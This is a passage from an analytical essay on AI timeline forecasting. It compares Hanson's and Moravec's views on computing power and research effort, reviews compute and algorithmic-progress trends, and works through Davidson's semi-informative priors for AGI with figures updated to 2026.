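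The failures for language, analogy and video are closer to one failure than three, because large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data improved all three. AI Impacts had assumed that human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield reached human level, as if each subfield progressed at its own rate. It did warn that a few subfields might reach human level much earlier and be enough by themselves. In fact, one method improved many subfields together.

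Hanson had allowed for this in principle. In the AI Impacts interview he said that "if the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant", where a regime includes the problems, tools, people and incentives in a field. In 2019 he thought AI was still in a similar regime, but his own survey contained a hint that it was not. The first three answers about pace reported no change and the next three were mixed, but from July 2015 all three people who mentioned the pace said it had picked up in the last few years. Three people is a small sample, but they worked on different things and were describing the same years.

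Drawing the line through recent years instead doesn't remove the problem. In March 2025, Todd published projections of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if the trend continued. They turned out to be too low, as he reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

### Hanson's later forecasts

Hanson has moved away from the survey but still expects long timelines. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he gave a median date of roughly 2150 for human-level AI and said he was "pretty sure" it would not arrive within thirty years. That median is earlier than his 2012 figures would suggest, since progress of 10 percent in twenty years extrapolates to 2192 and 5 percent to 2392.

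This time he argued from how much the economy pays for different kinds of work. He said human workers earn the most by far, followed by machines in general, then computers, with AI a distant last. AI's share, he said, had long been very low and was rising very slowly. He was also wary of impressive demonstrations, because in 1983 they had persuaded him to leave graduate school for a career in AI, and he later decided he had badly misjudged how far AI still had to go.

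Hanson's latest known estimate is from July 2024. Liron Shapira, who debated him, reports in *Robin Hanson AI X Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* that Hanson said AGI could take a hundred years, again judging by how fast AI was replacing human workers. In *The End of Culture*, from July 2026, Hanson still describes AIs replacing humans wholesale in the economy as a future event, but he doesn't say when.

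Others now expect it much sooner, or think it has happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, people with strong forecasting records gave a median of 2047 for AI that beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs, assuming it comes this century. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, think the evidence for it is clear. Some of this disagreement is about definitions, because a system could match people on most mental tasks years before employers reorganise their work around it.

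A clever demonstration can't inflate Hanson's newer measure, since someone has to pay for the work. But the measure tracks how much AI is used rather than what it can do, and the extrapolation is still a straight line. If AI's share of pay starts very small and doubles every few years, it will look negligible for most of the time it takes to become large.

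## Choosing the measure: years, computing power or research effort

A forecaster who extends past progress in a straight line has to choose what to measure it against. Hanson's respondents used years, which treats 1975 and 2025 as equal opportunities to make progress. But there were many more researchers in 2025, and they had far faster computers. If progress depends mainly on computing power and research effort, the slow decades may be weaker evidence about AI's future pace than their length suggests.

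### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In his 1998 paper on when hardware would match the human brain, Moravec noted that many experienced researchers expected human-level machines to take a few centuries, since fifty years of work had produced machines that barely matched an insect. He replied that AI had "marked time" for thirty of those years.

By Moravec's account, computers doubled in capacity every two years until 1980 and every 18 months in the 1980s. Capacity therefore doubled nearly 17 times between 1960 and 1990, an increase of about 100,000-fold. But the computers that ran AI programs became much cheaper over those years and hardly any faster. The table's price for the 1970s comes from Moravec's later recollection in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), and the rest of the table comes from the 1998 paper.

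| Period | Typical machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | about $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

In the 1950s the few AI centres had some of the world's largest computers. After 1960 their sponsors paid only for medium-sized ones, and in the 1970s, when military funding shrank, laboratories made do with ageing equipment. Funding improved a little in the early 1980s, but by then more groups were sharing it. Weapons laboratories, by contrast, kept upgrading to new supercomputers, according to *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000).

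Some researchers also thought they had enough computing power. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, argued that existing computers could support human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. He joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec's flat line measures computing power per machine, not per researcher. Researchers had to share a PDP-10, but a workstation in the mid-1980s often had only one user. Each researcher's computing power was therefore growing, even though a single program ran no faster.

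After 1990 the machines running AI programs got faster, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. The increase from 1 to 500 MIPS amounts to about nine doublings in eight years, after almost none in the previous thirty.

Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 1,000 MIPS to do the work of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that human-level performance would take 100 million MIPS. That is 26.6 doublings from 1 MIPS, and AI had completed nine of them by 1998. At the average pace since 1960, the rest would take about 75 years, but at the pace since 1990 they would take about 16.

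The computing power needed to match the human brain is also uncertain. Moravec's estimate rose from 1 million MIPS in 1974 to 10 million in the mid-1980s and 100 million in 1998. Each tenfold increase requires more than three additional doublings of computing power.

### What faster machines made possible

Moravec's best evidence that computing speed mattered came from computer vision, his own field. He matched each task that a program had to do in real time with the speed it needed.

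| Speed | Vision task |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | track a white line or spot against a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | follow a complex grey patch, as cruise missiles did |
| 100 MIPS | follow something moderately unpredictable, such as a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | build a rough three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last row is partly an extrapolation from the bin-picking demonstrations, whose hour of work would shrink to under four seconds.

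Speed also mattered for tasks without a deadline. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS it would have needed nearly five years, and few researchers would have waited that long to find out whether it worked.

Robot navigation shows how hard it is to separate the effects of better hardware and better methods. In 1980 the Stanford Cart, a robot using a 1-MIPS computer, took five hours to cover 30 metres and mapped only a few dozen points in the room. In 2000, Moravec's group used 1,000 MIPS to turn about the same number of camera views into a dense three-dimensional map. The computer was a thousand times faster, but in 1992 the group had also found tricks that cut the computation needed for such maps a hundredfold. Some of the progress that the ladder of vision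 tasks attributes to hardware probably came from better programs.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson was more open to Moravec's argument than his later forecasts might suggest. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), he said the argument had made him seriously consider becoming much more optimistic about how soon AI would arrive. But he wanted to know whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one available to any researcher.

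If AI progress depended on the typical computer, sponsors could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it depended on the best computer, Moravec's history of ordinary machines was irrelevant, and he needed a history of the fastest ones. Hanson thought that before 1990 some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, which contained thousands of small processors.

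Moravec replied that AI had never been able to afford a real supercomputer, and that the Connection Machines were little use. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. He got at most about 40 MIPS of useful work from it, while his desktop workstation already ran at 20 MIPS. He said that outside chess and a few fields such as oil exploration and intelligence work, AI programs had no access to the fastest computers.

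He accepted that concentrating the equipment would help a little. Giving all of it to 1 percent of AI sites would make their computers 100 times more powerful, which was worth about seven years of normal improvement. But he expected the political backlash to cost the field 90 percent of its funding. Hanson pointed out that the researchers at the chosen sites would still be better off, since a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers would give each of them ten times as much.

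Moravec then built a simple model. It assumes that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, as does a 100-MIPS computer with support. It also assumes that the price of computing power halves every year and that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. The last column below is the product of his figures for researchers and years.

| Researchers | Computing power each | AI possible in year | Researcher-years by then |
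|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2× | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8× | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100× | 14 | 140 |

Firing 99 percent of the researchers brings the hardware forward by only six years, because computer prices are falling so fast. Moravec's calculation leaves out the saved salaries, but spending them on computers would bring the hardware forward by only about another year. The ten remaining researchers would have to make every necessary discovery in 140 researcher-years. He didn't think they could do enough trial and error in that time, because much of research depended on luck and so took many attempts.

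This answer was sensible, but if AI needs many researchers as well as fast computers, MIPS can't be the only measure of progress. Hanson said the model still needed a "production function", a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers would make with a given amount of computing power. He added that without a penalty for having many researchers work at once, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

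He also objected that faster computers would not obviously help the fields that had stalled. Vision, speech and chess had improved with hardware, but many AI researchers had avoided them because they needed so much computing power. These researchers had chosen problems where they thought the shortage was knowledge, meaning facts about the world that someone had to put into the program. Another commentator, Wlodzislaw Duch, recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project had emphasised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second, and not much had come of it.

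Moravec replied that the founders had tried to copy only conscious thought, when most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power and knowledge. Hanson asked whether that knowledge would accumulate as fast as hardware improved. Moravec did not answer directly, and said only that computing power was what limited AI "under current circumstances".

Later events gave Moravec's view more support than his own arguments had. Language models acquired their knowledge by learning from text, which took vast computing power, whereas Cyc's staff spent decades writing knowledge down by hand with much less success. So the fields that seemed short of knowledge were also short of computing power. But they lacked digital text and good learning methods too, which a supercomputer in 1980 would not have supplied.

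### The production function Hanson asked for

Economists have since tried to estimate something close to Hanson's formula. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how research compute per employee changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 as wages rose relative to the price of compute. When wages rise, a company will buy much more compute if it can easily replace people with it, but not if it needs both in fixed proportions.

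The elasticity of substitution measures how easily compute can replace researchers. A value of 2 means that compute per employee rises 2 percent when wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu's main model gave 2.58, so compute could easily replace researchers. Their other model counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest AI models, since experiments on bigger models need more compute. It gave a value indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

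The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a far higher estimate, in which OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. If the ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong.

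The 90 percent figure supports Moravec's emphasis on trial and error. Leading companies now do roughly what Hanson suggested, concentrating huge computers in a few places, but they use most of their computing power to test ideas.

### Why another record shows no flat line

We can also measure computing power by how much was used to train programs that learn. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the number of calculations in the final training run of each of 123 milestone systems.

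"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" reports that training compute doubled every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2010, with a likely range of 17 to 29 months. The abstract rounds this to 20 months and the conclusion gives 18, but 21.3 matches the trend's rise from 3 × 10⁴ calculations in 1952 to 2 × 10¹⁴ in 2010. After 2010 the doubling time fell to 5.7 months for most systems. Training compute for a separate group of very large systems, beginning with AlphaGo in 2015, started much higher and doubled about every ten months.

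At 21.3 months per doubling, training compute grew about 120,000-fold between 1960 and 1990. That is close to Moravec's figure for computers in general, but far from his estimate that the computing power available to AI stayed flat.

Most of the conflict arises because MIPS measures only how fast a computer runs, while training compute also depends on how long it runs. On the trend line, training a notable system took about 700,000 calculations in 1960 and about 80 billion in 1990. If each instruction did one calculation, a 1-MIPS computer would finish the 1960 job in less than a second and the 1990 job in about a day. A calculation often took several instructions, so the 1990 job might have taken days or weeks, but it was still possible. Researchers could therefore increase training compute for thirty years without a faster machine. By 2010, a typical job would have taken the same computer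 more than six years.

The two records also cover different programs. Sevilla and colleagues included only machine-learning systems, and chose them for their importance. They found 19 from before 2010, or about one every three years. Most AI researchers in those decades wrote rules by hand, and Moravec described the computers they normally used. Systems that later became famous may also have had better equipment than most.

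Which record to use depends on the task. A robot has to decide quickly whether to turn left, so Moravec's flat line is a fair measure of what held back robotics and real-time vision. The rising line suits learning programs better, because they can train overnight and then work quickly. These programs were getting more compute throughout, though from a tiny base, so it is an exaggeration to say that all of AI stalled for lack of it.

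### Training compute up to 2026

Growth has stayed fast since Sevilla's data ended. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing about ten-thousandfold in total. xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Its successor, Grok 4, had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

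Epoch AI finds that longer training runs have accounted for about a third of this growth in computing power since 2018. The rest comes from using more and better chips.

The figures for the last two years are less certain, because Cunningham and colleagues found little data on training compute since 2024. A larger training run also doesn't guarantee a better model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect it lacked other companies' improvements in method. A forecaster who counts only compute would have expected a larger gain.

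### Counting research effort

Research effort is harder to measure than compute, especially for the slow decades. Moravec assumed 1,000 researchers for his model rather than counting them, and many of SIGART's members may have done no research.

The recent figures depend heavily on who counts as an AI researcher. *Position* (2024), which argues that machine learning researchers should publish their failed experiments, cites two measures. AI publications of all kinds more than doubled between 2010 and 2021, to almost 500,000. A narrower count of papers per month doubled about every 23 months, a rate that would produce nearly six doublings over the same eleven years. The number of papers can also grow faster than the number of researchers if each one writes more.

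Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown faster still, doubling or tripling every year between 2023 and 2025 according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. These numbers include sales and office staff, and some of the new researchers came from universities or other companies, so the field as a whole must have grown more slowly.

More researchers don't bring proportionally faster progress if the easy discoveries come first. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) discusses work by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, who found that research productivity across many industries halves about every 13 years. Society must therefore double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate. Maintaining the steady doubling of computer chip density that AI relied on came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Besides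 a shortage of easy discoveries, some researchers blame politics and rigid hierarchies within science for the decline.

AI seems to have needed a much faster increase in effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. They also estimate that research inputs, including staff and experimental compute, roughly triple each year. Each tripling of effort therefore goes with a tripling of efficiency, so the yearly rate of improvement has stayed about the same while the effort behind it has grown greatly.

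Recent progress looks less impressive when measured by research effort than by calendar years. The slow decades look better, since a small field produced back-propagation and the statistical methods behind speech recognition. A forecaster who uses this measure to explain away the slow progress of the past must also accept that future progress may need ever more research effort. AI systems may supply some of that effort, but Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests they are not yet adding enough for progress to keep accelerating unless other inputs also grow.

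### Methods that need large computers

Computing power and better methods, treated so far as separate inputs, may be linked, because some methods are much better than their rivals only when they run on large computers.

An earlier study estimated that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain. They trained small models with and without the main improvements of the period and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient at that size. The total was still below 100 after they added published estimates for improvements they had not tested.

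They then repeated the comparison at several sizes. The transformer's main predecessor for language was the LSTM, a network that reads text one piece at a time. In the small experiments, a modern transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at a low standard of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. If that trend continued, switching from LSTMs to early transformers would have made training 352 times as efficient at the scale of 2023. Balancing network size and the amount of training text better, which also matters more for large models, added a factor of 3.7.

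Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Those two changes produced 88 percent of it, measured in doublings. A laboratory with small computers would have received little of that benefit. For training runs of 10¹⁶ calculations, they estimate that better methods made training perhaps 20 times more efficient, less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from a decade of better hardware.

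The extrapolation is long, because the largest networks tested had fewer than 30 million adjustable numbers, tiny by the standards of 2023. A small error in the trend would therefore change the total a great deal. The experiments also did not test the choice of training data. Another researcher thinks the 22,000-fold figure is about ten times too high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes the opposite assumption, that better methods help equally at every size, and leaves testing it to later work.

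If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the shortage of compute that Moravec described did more harm than he claimed. It would have slowed the programs of the time and also kept researchers from seeing which ideas were worth pursuing. A method that needs a large computer may perform no better than its rivals on a small one, so a sensible researcher in 1980 might have tried it and given up. Neural networks fit this description, since they stayed marginal for decades and then became dominant within a few years of getting enough compute and data. But nobody has tested the methods of the 1970s with far more compute, and many of them might have failed with any amount.

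The same result makes it harder to choose a measure. If better methods depend on larger computers, we can't add the two together as separate causes of progress, and slower growth in computing power would probably slow progress in methods too.

### The slow decades in three units

The table compares the slow decades with the years since AlexNet.

| Measure | 1970–2010 | 2012–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 40 | 14 |
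| Doublings of training compute | about 23 | 30 to 32 |
| Researcher-years (slow decades = 1) | 1 | from nearly 2 to over 30 |

The compute figures for 1970–2010 use the doubling time from Sevilla and colleagues. For the later period, the measured doubling times give 30 doublings, and comparing the trend line in 2012 with Grok 4's training run gives 32. The researcher-year figures are much rougher. The low figure assumes that the field doubled every 11 years throughout, the slowest growth that fits the broad count of publications. The high figure assumes that the field grew as fast as the narrower count of papers from 2012 onward.

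The slow decades make up nearly three quarters of the record when it is measured in years, but more than half of the record dates from after 2012 when it is measured in either computing power or research effort. Someone who thinks progress depends on these inputs should therefore give the recent years more weight than someone who thinks it depends on time.

Changing the measure from years to computing power doesn't by itself make human-level AI look close, though. Hanson's early respondents typically said their subfields had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability in the twenty years to 2012. At the same rate per year, they would have covered about 9 to 17 percent by 2026. Training compute doubled about 14 times in those twenty years and about 31 times afterwards, so at the same rate per doubling they would have covered about 16 to 32 percent, which still looks too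 low for language. Either the respondents underestimated how far their fields had come, or later doublings brought more progress than earlier ones.

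## Turning years without success into a probability

A cruder forecasting method uses only the fact that researchers have tried to build human-level AI since 1956 without success, so it doesn't require an estimate of how far AI has come. The forecaster treats each year as an attempt, counts the failures and works out the chance that the next attempt succeeds.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After *N* sunrises in a row, the chance of another is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). By the same reasoning, after *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2).

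Another way to get this result is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that if we counted only real successes, any technology that nobody had yet invented would have zero chance of ever arriving.

Davidson (2021) applied Laplace's rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, counting only AGI that costs no more than a human doing the same work. There were 64 failed years between the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 and the end of 2020, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021. The chance of failing for 16 more years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, or about 80 percent. The rule therefore gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

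The rule gives implausibly high chances of success when applied in 1956. With no failures yet, *n* is 0, so the chance of success is 1/2 in the first year and 91 percent within ten years. These figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. The ten-year figure rises to 99 percent if each attempt lasts a month and falls to 83 percent if each lasts two years.

In an online discussion, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Davidson agreed that the Dartmouth founders' optimism was some reason to start with a higher probability. But he wasn't sure that even they would have put the chance of success in one year at 50 percent, and he thought they would have been wrong if they had. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. A forecaster who ignores this in 1956 will still be too optimistic in 2020, because the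 rule lowers the probability only in response to the failures since 1956.

### Davidson's four choices

Davidson kept Laplace's method but let the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule had fixed or that he had himself taken for granted:

- the first-trial probability, which is the chance one would have given the first attempt before seeing any failures
- the number of virtual successes, which sets how firmly one holds that starting belief
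- the year in which to start counting
- what counts as an attempt, or trial

Together these choices give a prior, a probability held before considering other evidence. Davidson calls it "semi-informative" because it uses a little general knowledge about research but nothing about how AI works.

If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. Davidson preferred *N* = 300 and *v* = 1, which gives a yearly chance of 1/364 after 64 failures. With one virtual success, the chance of at least one success in the next *k* years is *k*/(*N* + *n* + *k* − 1). For the 16 years to 2036, this is 16/379, or about 4 percent.

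Virtual successes are the least intuitive of the four. Suppose someone starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 and then sees 100 failures. With one virtual success, the chance falls to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, and with a tenth of one, it falls to 1/1,100. Davidson thought that with ten the estimate fell too little, because a century of failure is fairly surprising if the yearly chance is 1/100. He thought that with a tenth it fell too much, and he settled on values between a half and one. One virtual success also makes the starting belief easy to interpret. For example, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means a 50 percent chance of success within 299 years.

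### Where the 1/300 comes from

The first-trial probability matters most. Davidson could not measure it directly, so he estimated it from each of four reference classes.

| Reference class | Davidson's reasoning | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 25% chance within 100 years (cautious) or 50% within 50 years (optimistic) | 1/300 or 1/50 |
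| Transformative technologies under development in 2020 | of ten such projects, expect fewer than 0.5 to succeed in a decade | below 1/100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | perhaps two in all of history | below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1 in 170 open conjectures solved each year | about 1/170 |

He gave the most weight to the first class. He listed 11 examples of research fields achieving ambitious goals, which took a median of 75 years. The list includes only successes, so the figure is cautious to allow for the failures left out. The conjectures have the best data but probably the least in common with AGI.

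Davidson called all of these arguments fairly weak. He favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and cheap gold from lead, and how long technologies took to go from first idea to realisation. He didn't know what probabilities these would produce. A class that includes immortality would surely make AGI look harder than the 11 successes do, and I can't see a neutral way to decide how much weight each class deserves.

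A forecast can also count the same failures twice. Davidson admitted that knowing nobody had built AGI by 2020 may have influenced his range. If so, the 1/300 already partly accounts for the slow decades, and adjusting for them again makes the forecast too low.

### What thirty years of failure are worth

The slow decades from 1971 to 2000 raised the count of years without success from 14 to 44. Under Davidson's preferred settings, those thirty extra years reduce the yearly chance of success from 1/314 to 1/344, a fall of about 9 percent. Under Laplace's rule, they reduce it from 1/16 to 1/46, a fall of 65 percent.

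The table repeats the calculation for other starting beliefs. The last two columns show the chance of success in the ten years from 2027 to 2036, first with all 70 failures counted and then with those 30 left out.

| First-trial probability | Yearly chance after 1970 | Yearly chance after 2000 | Fall | 2027–2036, all failures counted | 2027–2036, thirty left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/16 | 1/46 | 65% | 12% | 20% |
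| 1/21 | 1/35 | 1/65 | 46% | 10% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 1/114 | 1/144 | 21% | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| 1/300 | 1/314 | 1/344 | 9% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,014 | 1/1,044 | 3% | 0.93% | 0.95% |

The second row represents a founder who in 1956 gave AI a 50 percent chance of success within 20 years. Between 1970 and 2000, that founder's estimate of the yearly chance of success should have fallen by nearly half. Someone who had always expected AI to take centuries should hardly have changed their estimate.

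With one virtual success, thirty years of failure lower the estimate by almost the same percentage as the chance the forecaster had given to success in that time. In 1970, a forecaster using Davidson's settings would have put the chance of AGI by 2000 at about 9 percent, and would have learned little when it didn't arrive. Laplace's rule would have put the chance at 67 percent, so a forecaster using it should have been surprised.

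The years without success also help to choose between starting beliefs. Suppose that in 1956 someone thought Laplace's rule and Davidson's settings were equally likely to be right. The chance of 64 straight years without success was about 1.5 percent under Laplace's rule and 82 percent under Davidson's settings. By 2020 this person should have been about 98 percent confident in Davidson's settings.

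The long record is therefore strong evidence against the founders' timetable but weak evidence against a moderate one. It also can't be the main reason for a very low forecast. With a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, the chance of success within 16 years starts at 1.6 percent, and 64 years without success reduce it only to 1.5 percent. Someone who gives AGI a 1 percent chance by 2036 needs another reason, such as a belief that it was always likely to take many centuries.

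### Choosing a different starting year

Moravec's argument that the slow decades lacked computing power fits into this framework. If AGI was impossible on the computers of 1980, we learn very little from the failure to build it then, and we should start counting from a later year. Davidson considered starting in 2000, when, on one estimate, a billion dollars could first buy roughly as much computing power as a human brain has.

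Starting the count in 2000 leaves out the slow decades completely but raises the probability of AGI only modestly. The chance of AGI by 2036, as estimated in 2020, rises from 4.2 to 4.8 percent with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and from 8.9 to 12 percent with 1/100. A forecaster who fully accepts Moravec's excuse therefore becomes only slightly more optimistic, unless they also think AGI is fairly easy once the hardware exists.

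One could instead start counting much earlier, since people have always wanted to automate their work. Counting every year from 5000 BC gives a lower chance by 2036, about 0.2 percent, but this treats a Bronze Age year as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by the amount of technological progress in it, the period before 1956 counted as only 139 modern years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance by 2036 was then 3.1 percent.

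### Trials that count researchers and computing power

Counting trials in calendar years doesn't account for how many people are working on AI, so Davidson tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far.

Davidson chose a percentage because of a standard economic model of research, in which technology improves at the rate δ*LA*^φ. *A* is the level of the technology, *L* is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. If φ is less than 1, as the evidence from other fields suggests, the level of technology is proportional to total researcher-years raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). Each 1 percent increase in total research therefore produces the same percentage improvement in technology. If φ is 0.5, for example, the improvement is about 2 percent. He assumed that every such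 improvement has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

A field growing at a steady rate gets the same number of these trials every year, and a faster-growing field gets more. Davidson used 4.3 percent a year for typical growth, based on American research from 1930 to 2014, and 11 percent for AI research, based on publications. A year of AI research therefore counts as about two and a half years in a typical field, which raises the central forecast for 2036 from 4 to 8 percent.

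This also makes the slow decades count for more. If AI research grew by 11 percent a year throughout, the thirty years from 1970 to 2000 count as about 74 typical years of failure and lower the yearly chance of success by 18 percent instead of 9. But the growth figure comes from more recent decades, and slower growth in the 1970s and 1980s would mean fewer failed trials.

Counting each researcher-year as one trial would give much more weight to recent decades, when the field was larger. Davidson rejected this method because it puts most of the probability in a period of about twenty years. It also leaves the forecaster just as confident of success next year even after a thousand years of failure.

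For computing power, he defined a trial as a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop any AI system. To weigh compute against research, he used a study which found that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given ImageNet score by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research had roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute. He also tried estimates based on the computation in a human childhood and in all of evolution.

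The table gives his results for the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020.

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The compute figures are higher partly because his central and high versions already give half their weight to a late start.

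To combine these results, Davidson initially gave 30 percent of the weight to each kind of trial and 10 percent to the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. He then reduced the weight of any version that had implied a high probability of AGI by 2020. His central estimate was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 percent chance by 2100. More cautious choices lowered the 2036 figure to 1 percent, and more aggressive ones raised it to 18 percent.

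If we allow that AGI may be impossible, a person who starts with a higher estimate of success on the first trial can end up with a lower forecast after many failures. Suppose someone starts with a 20 percent belief that AGI is impossible and otherwise uses Laplace's rule, which gives the first trial a 1/2 chance of success. By 2020 the failures have raised that belief above 90 percent, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is under 2 percent. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 instead, the belief in impossibility rises only to 29 percent, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3 percent.

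### The sums at the end of 2026

Counting 2026 as another failure brings the total to 70. No system yet meets Davidson's definition of AGI, though some researchers think AI already has human-level intelligence by less strict definitions. The table shows the updated chance of AGI by 2036. Every row except the first uses Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300.

| Method | Seen from the end of 2020 | Seen from the end of 2026 |
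|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, Laplace's rule | 20% | 12% |
| Calendar years | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Researcher-years | 8% | 5% |
| Compute, starting in 1956 | 7–13% | 7–13% |

The calendar-year figures fall mainly because ten years are left instead of sixteen. Under Davidson's settings, the six extra years without success reduce the yearly chance only from 1/364 to 1/370.

The compute figures haven't fallen, because compute has grown much faster than Davidson's cautious assumption. That assumption implied the largest training run would reach about 6 × 10²⁶ calculations in 2036, and Grok 4 had nearly reached this by 2025. The extra trials from this growth all failed, but a forecaster can also expect more trials in the next ten years. The low figure for 2026 assumes compute doubles half as often as it has since 2020, and the high figure assumes the recent pace continues, which would be extremely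 expensive.

Davidson calculated in advance that his combined estimate of 8 percent for 2036 should fall to 4.6 percent if there was no AGI by the end of 2025, and to about 4 percent if there was none by the end of 2028. Both figures use his 2021 projections for research and compute, so they are probably somewhat too low.

The calendar-year version with 1/300 gives AGI a low chance by 2036, and the chance doesn't reach 50 percent until 2395. That is close to the 2392 that comes from extending Hanson's 5 percent in a straight line, but only by coincidence. The straight line rules out AGI in the next decade, while this method gives it a 2.6 percent chance.

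### Objections to the method

One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the prior "useless" because AI research had no clear first trial whose chance of success anyone could sensibly estimate. Davidson's report offers a partial answer, which is to start from a belief about a longer period, such as a 25 percent chance of success in the first century. This implies a first-trial probability of about 1/300 if trials last a year and 1/3,600 if they last a month, and the resulting forecasts are practically the same. So the first trial doesn't need to be a real event. But the forecaster still has to guess what a sensible person in 1956 should have believed about the next hundred years, and the objection applies to that guess too.

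The method also assumes that the chance of success is the same in every trial, but AGI could hardly have appeared in 1957, when so many of the necessary pieces were missing. Davidson discussed this in his report and in his reply to two reviewers, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, and built a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements. In that version, the yearly chance starts very low, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. If the chance of success in the first century stays at about 25 percent, the chance by 2036 is 5.4 percent with two achievements and 6.9 percent with a hundred, compared with 4.2 percent in the simple version.

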